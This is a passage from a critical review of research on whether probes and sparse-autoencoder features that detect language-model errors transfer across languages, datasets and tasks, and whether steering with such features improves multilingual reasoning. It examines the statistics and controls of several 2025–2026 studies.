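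Gallifant and colleagues also used SAE features to predict whether a model would answer factual questions correctly, but they did not test those detectors across languages. The evidence on detecting errors across languages comes from studies that use probes on raw activations or summary statistics, without an SAE.

### Errors in Arabic and English

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, ran the test in both directions on six models. They used TruthfulQA, a set of English questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o translated the 817 questions into Arabic. The researchers corrected the translations by hand, kept 772 questions and set aside 193 of them for testing. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and its grades matched a bilingual human's on 91.1 percent of 180 answers sampled from all their datasets.

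Alansari and colleagues' detector uses changes in the model's activations between layers, not the activations themselves. They selected every second layer and compared its activations with those of the previous selected layer, using cosine similarity, which compares directions, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values has to move to match another. They did the same for the model's attention and averaged the results over the tokens of the answer. They also added statistics about the token probabilities, such as the probability of the model's top choice at its least certain step. A small neural network learned to predict errors from these numbers.

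The amount of change between layers could be similar in two languages even if the model uses entirely different features for each. Successful transfer would therefore suggest that errors disturb the model's processing in similar ways, but not that the same features mark errors in both languages.

The table gives the AUROC for each model, with the average over all six in the last row.

| Model | English detector on Arabic | Arabic detector on Arabic | Arabic detector on English | English detector on English |
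|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 0.507 | 0.647 | 0.573 | 0.699 |
| SILMA | 0.433 | 0.789 | 0.439 | 0.700 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.660 | 0.673 |
| Ministral | 0.634 | 0.794 | 0.664 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.597 | 0.698 |
| Aya | 0.734 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.829 |
| Average | 0.626 | 0.745 | 0.584 | 0.719 |

On Arabic answers, the English detectors keep on average about half of the Arabic detectors' advantage over guessing. In the other direction, the Arabic detectors keep about two fifths. Transfer varies widely between models. It is almost complete for Phi-4-mini in both directions and absent for SILMA. For Aya, it works well from English to Arabic but poorly from Arabic to English.

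SILMA's scores below 0.5 could mean that the signal reverses between the languages, but 0.433 is also compatible with no transfer, because an AUROC from 193 test questions has a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.05. Alansari and colleagues' error margins don't include this uncertainty, since they reflect only the randomness in training the detector.

They suggest that transfer depends on how the model was trained. ALLaM and SILMA specialise in Arabic and may keep the two languages more separate than multilingual models do. This would explain why the English detectors did worst on these two models. It fits less well with the results for the Arabic detectors, which did no better on the multilingual Aya than on ALLaM.

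Alansari and colleagues also shuffled one group of inputs at a time to see which mattered. Within one language, the detectors relied mostly on the changes in activations between layers. Across languages, shuffling any one group had only a small effect, so no group seems to carry a strong signal that transfers.

Token probabilities are lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, so the researchers did not keep the detectors fully frozen. They rescaled each input by its rank among the other answers in the same set, separately for the training and test sets. This uses no labels from the target language, so the results are still evidence of transfer, but the detector needs a batch of target-language answers before it can score any of them. The same-language detectors used a different scaling, fitted only to the training data, which may account for some of the difference between the columns.

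Under the grading rules, GPT-4o had to count answers such as "I don't know" as free of error. A detector could therefore score higher by recognising evasive answers, which the model may represent similarly in Arabic and English. Researchers could test this by excluding such answers.

The F1 scores make transfer look much better than the AUROCs do. For ALLaM, the English detector has an F1 of 0.810 on Arabic answers, despite an AUROC of 0.507. The published scores imply that about 73 percent of ALLaM's Arabic test answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.844.

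Alansari and colleagues also applied the English detectors to HalluScore, a separate collection of Arabic questions on topics such as Arab culture and religion. The average AUROC was 0.650, compared with 0.681 for detectors trained on HalluScore itself. On average, transfer was no worse than when only the language changed. However, the models rarely answered these questions correctly. Judging from the F1 scores, only about nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers counted as correct, so the results for individual models are very uncertain.

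### Translated answers

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) report the highest scores across several languages in *MULTIHALUDET*. They took questions with right and wrong answers from two English datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate them into French, Bangla and Amharic. Each translated answer kept its original label. They ran the texts through Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B and recorded statistics such as the size and spread of the activations at 32 layers. They then trained a set of classifiers on these statistics combined with next-token probabilities.

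| Language | AUROC on HaluEval | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.955 |
| Bangla | 0.891 | 0.876 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.758 |

These figures are for Mistral-7B, and those for LLaMA2-7B differ by at most 0.024. Because the labels stay fixed, every language has the same facts and the same share of wrong answers, so harder questions can't explain the lower scores in Amharic. Those scores could come from the models' weak command of Amharic or from poorer translations, although the researchers checked 100 examples per language in each dataset and judged 96 percent accurate.

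The same design means that the models did not write the answers they were tested on. The experiment tests whether a model's activations differ between reading right and wrong answers in Bangla, but not whether they differ when the model makes its own mistakes in Bangla, which a detector has to recognise in use. The experiment also excludes discordant questions.

TriviaQA has a further confound, because the right answers are the dataset's reference answers, while Gemma 2 2B wrote the wrong ones. A detector could separate them by style or length without any information about accuracy. Translation would preserve much of this difference, since short names and full sentences keep their form in French. None of the baselines classifies answers by length alone, which would show how much this matters.

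It is also unclear whether the experiment tests transfer. Alvi and colleagues describe the results as cross-lingual generalization but don't state which language they trained the detectors in. They used five-fold cross-validation in all of their experiments. If they did this separately for each language, they retrained the detector each time, and the results would show that the method works in several languages, but not that a detector built in one works in another. If they pooled the languages, translations of the same question could have ended up in both the training and the test data.

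### Hindi mixed with English

Many Hindi speakers mix English words into their sentences, a style known as Hinglish. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) cites Alvi and colleagues' results as evidence of strong transfer between languages and asks whether that transfer extends to mixed text. The experiment used 2,242 Hindi and 1,190 English questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. To create Hinglish versions of all the Hindi items, Singh aimed to replace 40 percent of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones from a bilingual dictionary.

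Three models answered the questions. Singh trained linear probes on raw activations from either the Hindi or the English items, chose the layer by its performance in that language, and tested the probes on Hinglish. The table gives the AUROC for activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer. The last two columns give cross-validated results within one language.

| Model and position | Hindi probe on Hinglish | English probe on Hinglish | Hinglish probe on Hinglish | English probe on English |
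|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompt | 0.953 | 0.898 | 0.932 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1, answer | 0.963 | 0.924 | 0.949 | 0.811 |
| Mistral, prompt | 0.939 | 0.917 | 0.893 | 0.755 |
| Mistral, answer | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.977 | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5, prompt | 0.943 | 0.876 | 0.962 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5, answer | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.981 | 0.837 |

Singh concludes that the signal survives code-mixing well. The numbers are high, but there are several reasons to doubt that the signal tracks accuracy.

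In all six rows, the English probes do better on Hinglish than on English. A detector that had learned to recognise inaccurate answers in English should normally work best in English. The reversal suggests that right and wrong answers in the Hinglish data also differ in some simpler way.

The labels may be responsible. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer. By this measure, Mistral answered 60.9 percent of the English questions faithfully but only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi ones, even though the answers were in the passages. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 81.5 percent in English to 3.3 percent in Hindi. Such low rates could occur if the models often understood the passage but answered in English, or in a sentence much longer than the reference. The probes might then detect the answer's language or length instead of its faithfulness, and that ability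 could easily transfer from Hindi to Hinglish. Singh acknowledges that the measure can penalise correct answers with different wording and expects this to affect all three kinds of text similarly, but the large gap between English and Hindi makes that doubtful.

Mistral's best Hindi probe at the end of the prompt adds to this suspicion. It reads layer 2, where the model has done very little processing, and still reaches 0.939 on Hinglish. A signal that appears this early is more likely to reflect something simple about the prompt than an assessment of whether the coming answer will be right.

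The Hindi probes also had an unfair advantage, because Singh trained them on the same 2,242 items that became the Hinglish test set. Their training data included every test passage and question with most of the words unchanged, usually with the same outcome. This may explain why they beat the probes trained on Hinglish in four of the six rows. The English items correspond to some of the Hindi ones, so the English probes may have benefited too, though less. A fairer test would keep all versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split.

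Finally, the mixed text is artificial. People who write Hinglish often spell Hindi words in Latin letters, and they switch languages less regularly than dictionary substitution does. Singh calls a test on natural text the most important next step.

### Programming languages

Code would allow a cleaner test, because researchers can ask for solutions to the same problem in Python, Java and C++ and grade all three programs with the same inputs and expected outputs. Grading Hindi answers by comparing words can mark a correct answer wrong because of a spelling variant or unusual phrasing, and grading programs by their outputs avoids this problem.

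To test transfer rather than retraining, researchers would have to select features on Python programs, freeze them, and use them on the same model's Java and C++ programs. A bug detector trained and tested on Java functions provides no evidence of transfer, however accurate it is. Neither do separate detectors for Python, Java and C++, even if all three work.

Researchers would also have to consider which languages resemble each other. Java and C++ both use braces and semicolons, while Python relies on indentation. A detector that transfers between Java and C++ but not to Python may depend on syntax. The error feature that Tahimic and Cheng found would be a good one to test, because it mostly promotes variants of Python's "None", while Java uses "null". If the feature predicted failures equally well in Java, it would be less likely to depend on a Python keyword.

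## Steering one language with features found in another

A detector that transfers to a second language can flag wrong answers there but doesn't correct them. Song and colleagues tried the harder task of improving a model's reasoning in Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Swahili by strengthening SAE features found in its English or Spanish solutions. They hypothesize that the model already has what it needs to solve many of the problems it fails in Korean, but that Korean text activates the relevant features too weakly.

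### How the method works

Song and colleagues used the assistant versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with one public SAE for layer 20 of each model. The contrast set consists of problems that the model solved in the source language $S$ but failed in the target language $T$. At every token of these solutions, they recorded which feature had the highest activation. Let $c_j^S$ be the number of successful source-language solutions in which feature $j$ was the strongest at least once, and $c_j^T$ the same count for the failed target-language solutions. The candidates are the features that were strongest somewhere in the successes and nowhere in the failures:

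$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{cand}} = \{\, j : c_j^{S} \ge 1 \ \text{and} \ c_j^{T} = 0 \,\}$$

They ranked the candidates by $c_j^S$ and dropped the top half, because they expected the most frequent ones to reflect general writing habits. They also dropped the bottom tenth. If ten candidates had counts of 20, 15, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the method would keep the four with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 1.

A feature can therefore be selected on very little evidence. Judging from the published accuracies, Gemma's English–Korean contrast set for school maths contains between 33 and 59 problems. If a feature is the strongest in only one solution in the set, it becomes a candidate if that solution is in English, which would happen half the time by chance.

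Each selected feature then gets a weight:

$$w_j = \mu_j^{S+} - \mu_j^{T+}$$

Here $\mu_j^{S+}$ is the feature's average activation over all tokens of the correct source-language solutions, and $\mu_j^{T+}$ is the same average for the correct target-language ones. While the model writes in the target language, the method adds the vector

$$\Delta x = \alpha \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} w_j\, d_j$$

to the layer 20 activations of every generated token, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of selected features and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The vector is the same for every problem. The paper does not state the value of $\alpha$.

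### Accuracy before and after steering

The tests used 311 multi-step symbolic reasoning problems from MATH500, 250 school maths problems from MGSM, and 798 ten-option psychology questions from MMLU-ProX. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering with features found in English. The English scores are without steering.

| Model and benchmark | English | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese | Swahili |
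|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH500 | 56.91 | 48.23 → 49.20 | 49.20 → 52.41 | 48.23 → 51.77 | – |
| Gemma, MGSM | 89.60 | 78.40 → 82.40 | 76.40 → 78.40 | – | 75.60 → 79.20 |
| Gemma, MMLU-ProX | 57.27 | 32.71 → 33.30 | 17.67 → 23.31 | 40.73 → 42.36 | 8.27 → 10.30 |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.63 | 60.77 → 63.70 | 64.95 → 66.60 | 63.67 → 66.56 | – |
| Qwen, MGSM | 95.20 | 80.40 → 82.00 | 79.60 → 80.00 | – | 15.20 → 19.60 |
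| Qwen, MMLU-ProX | 59.90 | 39.35 → 41.60 | 42.48 → 44.11 | 49.50 → 53.13 | 15.29 → 17.42 |

Accuracy also rose in all 20 comparisons with Spanish as the source language, usually by no more than with English. To express the gains as a share of the gap between the two languages, Song and colleagues define the recovery rate

$$R = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{steered}} - \text{acc}_T}{\text{acc}_S - \text{acc}_T}$$

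For Gemma in Korean on MATH500, this is (52.41 − 49.20) / (56.91 − 49.20), or 42 percent.

They conclude that steering closes 25 to 33 percent of the gap across both models and all three benchmarks, but this range fits only Gemma's averages on the two maths benchmarks. The next table shows the recovery rates calculated from accuracy averaged over the target languages.

| Model and source language | MATH500 | MGSM | MMLU-ProX |
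|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 31% | 25% | 8% |
| Gemma, Spanish | 33% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen, English | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen, Spanish | 45% | 11% | 8% |

Recovery rates for individual languages range from 1 to 69 percent, and the highest occur where the gap is small. On MATH500, for example, Gemma solved 13 more problems in Spanish than in Vietnamese, so a gain of seven problems counts as a recovery of 54 percent.

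### Sample size and controls

The Korean gain on MATH500 is 10 problems, from 153 to 163 out of 311. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the gain of 3.2 points. Since both scores come from the same problems, a better test would count how many answers changed in each direction, but Song and colleagues report only the net change. If steering corrected 10 answers and made no correct ones wrong, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it corrected 25 and made 15 correct ones wrong, the net change would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ problems, and a gain of 10 could easily be luck.

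All 40 comparisons went in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. However, they reuse the same problems and the same unsteered answers, so they are far from 40 independent tests.

The controls help more. They all use Gemma on MATH500 with English as the source. The table converts the published percentages into the number of problems gained or lost compared with no intervention. The fractional counts suggest that the results for random features are averages over several draws.

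| Intervention | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the selected features | +3 | +10 | +11 |
| Strengthen random features | −1.3 | −7.3 | +12.7 |
| Strengthen the most frequent candidates | −7 | −11 | −1 |
| Reverse the steering vector | −5 | −6 | −4 |
| Suppress the selected features in English | −9 | −21 | −15 |
| Suppress random features in English | −5.4 | −5.7 | −4.3 |

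In Vietnamese, random features gave slightly higher accuracy than the selected ones (52.30 percent against 51.77). Across the three languages, the selected features raised the number of problems solved by 24 and the random features by 4, but about 17 of that 20-problem difference come from Korean. The random results also range from a loss of 7 problems to a gain of 13, so steering with random features can change the score as much as steering with the selected ones.

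The reversed vector is a better control because it has the same features and size as the original. It lowered accuracy in all three languages, so the direction of the change seems to matter.

When the selected features were suppressed during English reasoning, the model solved 9 to 21 fewer problems, compared with 4 to 6 fewer for random features. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that English reasoning depends on the selected features. This is their most convincing result, but the random features may not be a fair comparison. Every selected feature was the strongest one at some point in an English solution, while most of the SAE's 16,384 features are inactive on any given token. If the researchers matched the random features only in number, those features would have had little activity to suppress. A fairer control would use random features that are equally active in English. Suppressing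 the selected features while the model writes English text without maths would also help show whether they are needed for English in general.

### The same problems for selection and evaluation

Song and colleagues selected features separately for each benchmark and language pair, and they do not report holding out separate problems for evaluation. The contrast set contains exactly the problems on which steering could raise the score to the level of English. A single vector can strengthen features that suit the topics of these problems, though it cannot store the answers to dozens of them. The rank window, the layer and $\alpha$ might also have been chosen partly using the test results, as the paper doesn't mention a validation set.

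*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design for a similar task. The researchers built their steering vectors from 100 training problems in the MATH benchmark, chose the steering strength on held-out data, and evaluated on the 500 test problems.

In the experiment closest to a held-out test, the researchers applied the features selected for Korean and for Thai to MGSM problems in two other languages, Bengali and Telugu.

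| Features used | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| Selected for Korean | 78.8% | 74.8% |
| Selected for Thai | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Selected for the language itself | 81.2% | 75.6% |

With the transferred features, the model solved eight more problems in Bengali and one or two more in Telugu. But MGSM contains the same 250 problems in every language, so the features were tested on translations of the problems used to select them. Features selected in the target language helped most, which Song and colleagues attribute to each language activating a different subset of features too weakly. Fitting the features to the test problems would also produce this pattern.

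### What the features and weights measure

The contrast set confounds language with correctness, and the weights make this worse because they compare correct English solutions with correct Korean ones. Suppose a feature's average activation is 3 in English solutions and 1 in Korean ones, whether or not the solutions are correct. Its weight is 2, although it carries no information about correctness in either language. A weight based on correctness would be the average for correct Korean solutions minus the average for incorrect ones, which is zero for this feature.

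Problems that the model solves in Korean but not in English could help distinguish between the two explanations. On these problems, a feature that tracks successful reasoning should be stronger in the Korean solution, while one that tracks English text should still be stronger in the English solution.

To find out what the selected features represent, Song and colleagues ran 40 MGSM problems through Gemma in English and Korean and recorded the tokens that most activated each of the 28 English–Korean features. Three responded only to the English words "of", "the" and "to". The other 25 were active in both languages. One of these responded to "per" and "/" in English and to "/" in Korean, and another to "make" and its Korean equivalent. The researchers describe these as language-independent reasoning concepts such as rate, quantity and requirement.

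The evidence supports a narrower claim, that some features respond to words with the same meaning in both languages. A feature that responds to "per" is useful in a problem about prices per kilo, but it would also be active in a wrong solution. Many of the supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested likewise responded to particular words. Being active somewhere in 40 pairs of maths solutions is also an easy test to pass, and Song and colleagues give no figure for unselected features for comparison.

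They also found that these features tend to peak lower in Korean. The feature for requirement, for example, peaked at 28.0 in Korean and 63.6 in English. They consider this consistent with their hypothesis that Korean activates reasoning features too weakly. But the selection rule favours features that peak lower in Korean, because it keeps only those that were strongest at some English token and at no token of the failed Korean solutions. Testing the hypothesis requires checking whether the features are stronger in correct Korean solutions than in incorrect ones.

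### Better reasoning or more usable answers

Steering might raise accuracy by helping the model produce an answer the grader can read. Before steering, Gemma got 8.27 percent of the Swahili psychology questions right, less than the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten options. The grader looked for a letter in a box or after the words "answer is", so it probably couldn't read many of Gemma's answers. The model also had to finish within 1,024 tokens, a tighter limit in languages whose text takes more tokens. Gemma's largest gain, 45 questions in Korean, came on this benchmark. Steering may have worked as it did with the translation feature in Gemma 2, where it mostly got the model to attempt the task. Song and colleagues don't report how many answers were cut off or unreadable.

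They checked whether steering made the model switch languages. The share of text in the target language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in 37 of 40 settings. In one exception, steering Gemma with Spanish features lowered the share in its Vietnamese solutions to MATH500 from 99.0 to 89.7 percent. By their count of whole responses, about nine solutions were no longer in Vietnamese, and the gain in this setting was seven problems. Switching languages is unlikely to explain much of the gain in the other settings.

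### Strengthening the target language instead

Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, also raised accuracy with SAE features, but they selected the features without using correctness and steered toward the target language instead of English. They ran 500 translated sentences through the assistant version of Gemma 3 12B. For each feature, they subtracted the average activation in the set $L$ of other languages from the average in the target language:

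$$\Delta_j = \mu_j^{T} - \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\lambda \in L} \mu_j^{\lambda}$$

They kept the three features with the largest absolute differences in the last layer. They added these features' directions at the last token of the prompt, weighted by $\Delta_j$ and a strength $\alpha$.

| Benchmark | Task | Options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 2 | 54.50% | 65.78% |
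| XNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 45.64% | 49.75% |
| PAWS-X | Judge whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 54.78% | 62.62% |

The statistics are much stronger than those for the maths experiments. Wang and Koehn chose $\alpha$ on validation questions and measured accuracy on separate test questions. Their confidence intervals for the average gains all exclude zero.

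But these gains don't require a better understanding of the questions. After the last layer, the model only normalises the activations and multiplies them by a fixed vector for each possible next token. Let $u$ be the difference between the vectors for "A" and "B", including the fixed part of the normalisation. The model prefers "A" when $u \cdot x > 0$. Adding the steering vector $v$ changes this condition to

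$$u \cdot x + \alpha\,(u \cdot v) > 0$$

Because the second term is the same for every question in a language, steering at this point can change how readily the model answers "A", but it cannot add information about the question.

Suppose $u \cdot x$ is 3 and 2 on two questions where "A" is right, and 1 and 0.5 on two where "B" is right. The model answers "A" every time and gets half right. If steering subtracts 1.5 from each value, the model gets all four right. Unsteered scores of about 54 percent on the two-option benchmarks suggest that Gemma strongly preferred one letter.

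Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number cannot change the sign of $u \cdot x$, and a control that scaled $x$ this way barely changed accuracy. When the researchers rewrote the Chinese XNLI questions in Latin letters, the activations of the three Chinese features fell to 27 percent or less of their original level, yet steering still raised accuracy from 35.00 to 49.75 percent. Removing the most distinctive Estonian feature from the steering vector raised Estonian XCOPA accuracy by 10.5 points. Adding a constant tuned on the same validation questions to the score for "A" would show how much of the gain remains unexplained.

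On MGSM, where Gemma has to write out a solution, steering at this position can change only the first token. The average gain across four languages was 0.6 points when the researchers tuned the steering strength for each language and 2.1 points when they used the same strength for all four.

This explanation does not directly apply to Song and colleagues' experiment, because they intervened at layer 20 and at every generated token, so later layers could use the change. But it shows that a gain on held-out questions can come from something other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

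Wang and Koehn also tested a method without an SAE, which mapped each question's activations toward their English equivalents. It did better than the three features on XCOPA and on PAWS-X, where it reached 67.53 percent, but worse on XNLI. Because the added vector depends on the question, it can do more than shift a preference between letters. The result gives some support to the idea that moving activations toward English helps.

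*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also points to the role of language. The study added a language-specific offset to the raw activations of models given worked examples in English. Accuracy on MGSM rose by up to 4.9 points, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was about as high as when the model translated the examples first. An offset between languages can apparently improve maths answers without anyone searching for features of successful reasoning.

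Song and colleagues' results bear on whether using correctness to select features adds anything to such an offset. Their method did better than steering along differences in raw activations in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 2.4 points compared with 0.6. This suggests that the selection helps, although they don't say how they chose the steering strength for either method. A closer comparison would keep the SAE and the weights but select features without using correctness.

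### Changing which fact a model gives

Language can also affect which of several true answers a model gives, such as which nationality it names for someone with two citizenships. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Manev computed the steering vectors from raw activations, without an SAE, by pairing the answer preferred in English with the one preferred in the target language for each question, then averaging the differences between the paired answers' activations.

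Manev repeatedly sampled answers and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the English answers and those in the target language. This distance is zero when two distributions are identical. The table gives the distances for the answer-pairing method that produced the most reliable effects. A "persona prompt" is an instruction to answer like a typical person from the country in question.

| Target language | No intervention | Steering | Persona prompt |
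|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.490 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.436 | 0.396 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.411 |

Steering moved the answers in the intended direction, but the prompt moved them further. Steering also changed answers that needed no correction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector moved answers on 182 ordinary subjects away from the original distribution and improved only 36. On 150 questions about everyday customs, such as when people eat dinner, the model chose the option typical of the target culture 49 times without intervention, 50 times with steering and 129 times with the prompt.

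Manev concludes that the inconsistency comes at least partly from which answer the model selects, since it can give the other answer in English when something prompts it to. This resembles the claim that Korean fails to activate abilities the model already has. However, neither answer in these pairs has to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can replace errors with correct answers. The experiment also suggests a baseline that the maths experiments lack, which is a prompt telling the model to work through the problem in English and answer in Korean.

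### Steering toward correct reasoning directly

If the gains in Korean came from a general representation of correct reasoning, steering along that representation should also work within one language. The evidence for this is weak. Steering Gemma 2 2B toward working code broke more programs than it fixed. Ma and colleagues strengthened three features that distinguish maths reasoning from ordinary text in Gemma 3 12B. None improved accuracy on either of two hard benchmarks, and one lowered it from 37.9 to 13.6 percent on graduate-level science questions. A weaker intervention might have lowered it less.

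Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, ran a more thorough test on raw activations. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target number, writing down each step and backtracking at dead ends. A program can check after every step whether the target is still reachable, so the researchers had exact labels for whether the model was on the right track and whether its final answer was correct.

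Probes predicted the final outcome better than chance from early in the solution, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with three kinds of directions: the weights of a probe, the difference of means, and a vector optimised to make correct final answers more likely. They chose the settings on validation data. The best results on 256 test problems came from a difference of means, which corrected five answers and broke four, and an optimised vector, which corrected five and broke three. Steering at more points in the solution mostly broke more answers.

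The model is tiny and has learned only one game, so larger models may differ. The result is also consistent with the gains Song and colleagues report, because their steering vector is largely a difference between languages. A shift toward English could help a model that reasons better in English, even if no direction in its activations represents correct reasoning.

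## Transfer across datasets and tasks

Translating a benchmark keeps the content of its questions, so a detector can succeed in the target language by responding only to that content. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of geography questions correctly but only 40 percent of chemistry questions, in both English and Korean. With 100 questions on each topic, a feature that is active on every chemistry question and no geography question is active on 60 of the 80 wrong answers and 40 of the 120 right ones. Its AUROC is 0.71 in both languages, so it appears to transfer perfectly, but it does not distinguish wrong chemistry answers from right ones and would score 0.5 on a set of history questions.

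Testing on new questions exposes such a detector. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that earlier tests of SAE features on unfamiliar data mostly changed only the language. Most of the cross-language experiments on errors have the same limitation, although Alansari and colleagues also tested their English detectors on separately written Arabic questions.

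### SAE features for unanswerable questions

Heindrich and colleagues kept the language fixed and changed the dataset. They searched an assistant version of Gemma 2 for features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Answerability is a property of the question and differs from correctness, since a model can get an answerable question wrong.

| Dataset | Examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
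|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2,000 for selection, 1,800 for testing | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | 484 | A very short passage doesn't contain the answer |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question comes with the passage from a similar question |
| Equations | 2,000 | The final equation includes a variable with no value |
| Celebrities | 600 | The question asks for the age of an invented person |

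They measured roughly 131,000 features at the last token of each SQuAD prompt, fitted a slope and an intercept to each feature, and ranked the features by cross-validation. They then applied the best ones to the other datasets without refitting.

The main experiments used each feature's value before the SAE's activation function sets small values to zero. This value is a linear function of the raw activations, like the output of a linear probe, so comparing features with probes means comparing the choice of one of 131,000 ready-made directions with fitting a new one to the data. Using values after the activation function left fewer usable features but led to the same overall conclusions.

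On new SQuAD questions, the best features had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probes about 0.9, which fits the earlier finding that SAE features rarely beat probes within one dataset. The ranking was much less clear on the other datasets. At layer 31, several features and the probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on the celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. Results at layer 20 were generally worse. When Heindrich and colleagues selected features and trained probes on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, transfer was often much worse.

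The probes' accuracy on the other datasets also varied widely with the choice of SQuAD training questions, even though ten probes trained on different random samples had very similar directions. How well a single probe transfers is therefore weak evidence about probes in general. The wording of the prompt seems to matter less, since five rephrasings of the SQuAD instructions barely changed the accuracy of either the features or the probe.

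A search on each dataset found at least one feature with an accuracy above 80 percent. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good features exist but the usual search fails to find those that generalise. The result also fits the simpler explanation that the model has no general representation of answerability. A missing sentence in a passage and an invented celebrity have little in common, so it would be unsurprising if different features responded to them.

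Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature. That feature is an optimistic benchmark, because researchers can identify it only after seeing the new dataset's labels.

### A direction learned from trivia

Experiments on raw activations with correctness as the label give clearer evidence. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters about 60,000 questions from TriviaQA. They recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model answered, and computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for questions the model got right and those it got wrong. They chose the layer using 10,000 trivia questions that they didn't use again. They didn't use the other five datasets to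 choose the layer or compute the direction.

As a baseline, they trained a classifier on a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text. This classifier has no access to the answering model's activations. The table gives the AUROC for both methods, averaged over the six models.

| Test dataset | Example | Trivia direction | Range over models | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Name of the four Hindu holy books | 0.78 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.81 |
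| Cities | Country in which Hungerford lies | 0.84 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.83 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.44 |
| Notable people | Birth year of Thabo Mbeki | 0.75 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.66 |
| Olympic medals | Winner of a 1948 gymnastics event | 0.66 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.57 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the direction for five of the six models. The words of a question are apparently enough to predict whether a model will get it wrong, so a high AUROC within one dataset is only weak evidence of what the model represents. The direction did much better than the classifier on cities, people and simple arithmetic, which is good evidence that the activations contain some information about a model's chances of success that applies beyond trivia.

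The comparison isn't perfect, because the two methods differ in more than their inputs. The text classifier learns 3,072 weights, so it can more easily fit quirks of the trivia questions than a difference of averages can. Taking the difference of averages on the text embeddings would show how much this matters.

On GSM8K, the direction performed close to chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate directions, but this doesn't fit the good results on simple sums. The difficulty seems to lie in multi-step problems. The models probably also had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 36 percent of the problems, but in the experiments by Song and colleagues it solved 95 percent of the English MGSM problems, which come from GSM8K.

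The activations contain information about success on word problems, but the trivia direction doesn't capture it. A direction computed from GSM8K problems classified 65 to 67 percent of other GSM8K problems correctly, while the trivia direction classified 50 percent correctly. These scores seem to weight right and wrong answers equally, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

A threshold can fail on a new dataset just as it can in a new language. In Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked questions about cities well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy with the threshold chosen on trivia was exactly 50 percent. A direction and threshold learned from the city questions reached 77 percent. Heindrich and colleagues report accuracy with intercepts fitted on SQuAD, so some of the failures they found may be due to the threshold rather than the feature.

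The trivia direction may measure familiarity or confidence more than accuracy. Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", and those questions lay further toward the "wrong" end than questions the models attempted and got wrong. For Mistral 7B, the birth years of Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin had the highest scores among the correct answers. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. That score seems to reflect Milne's fame rather than the accuracy of the answer.

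### One signal of correctness or several

The failure on GSM8K agrees with an earlier claim by Orgad and colleagues (2024). According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but not between tasks that require different skills. They concluded that a language model has several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill, and no universal one.

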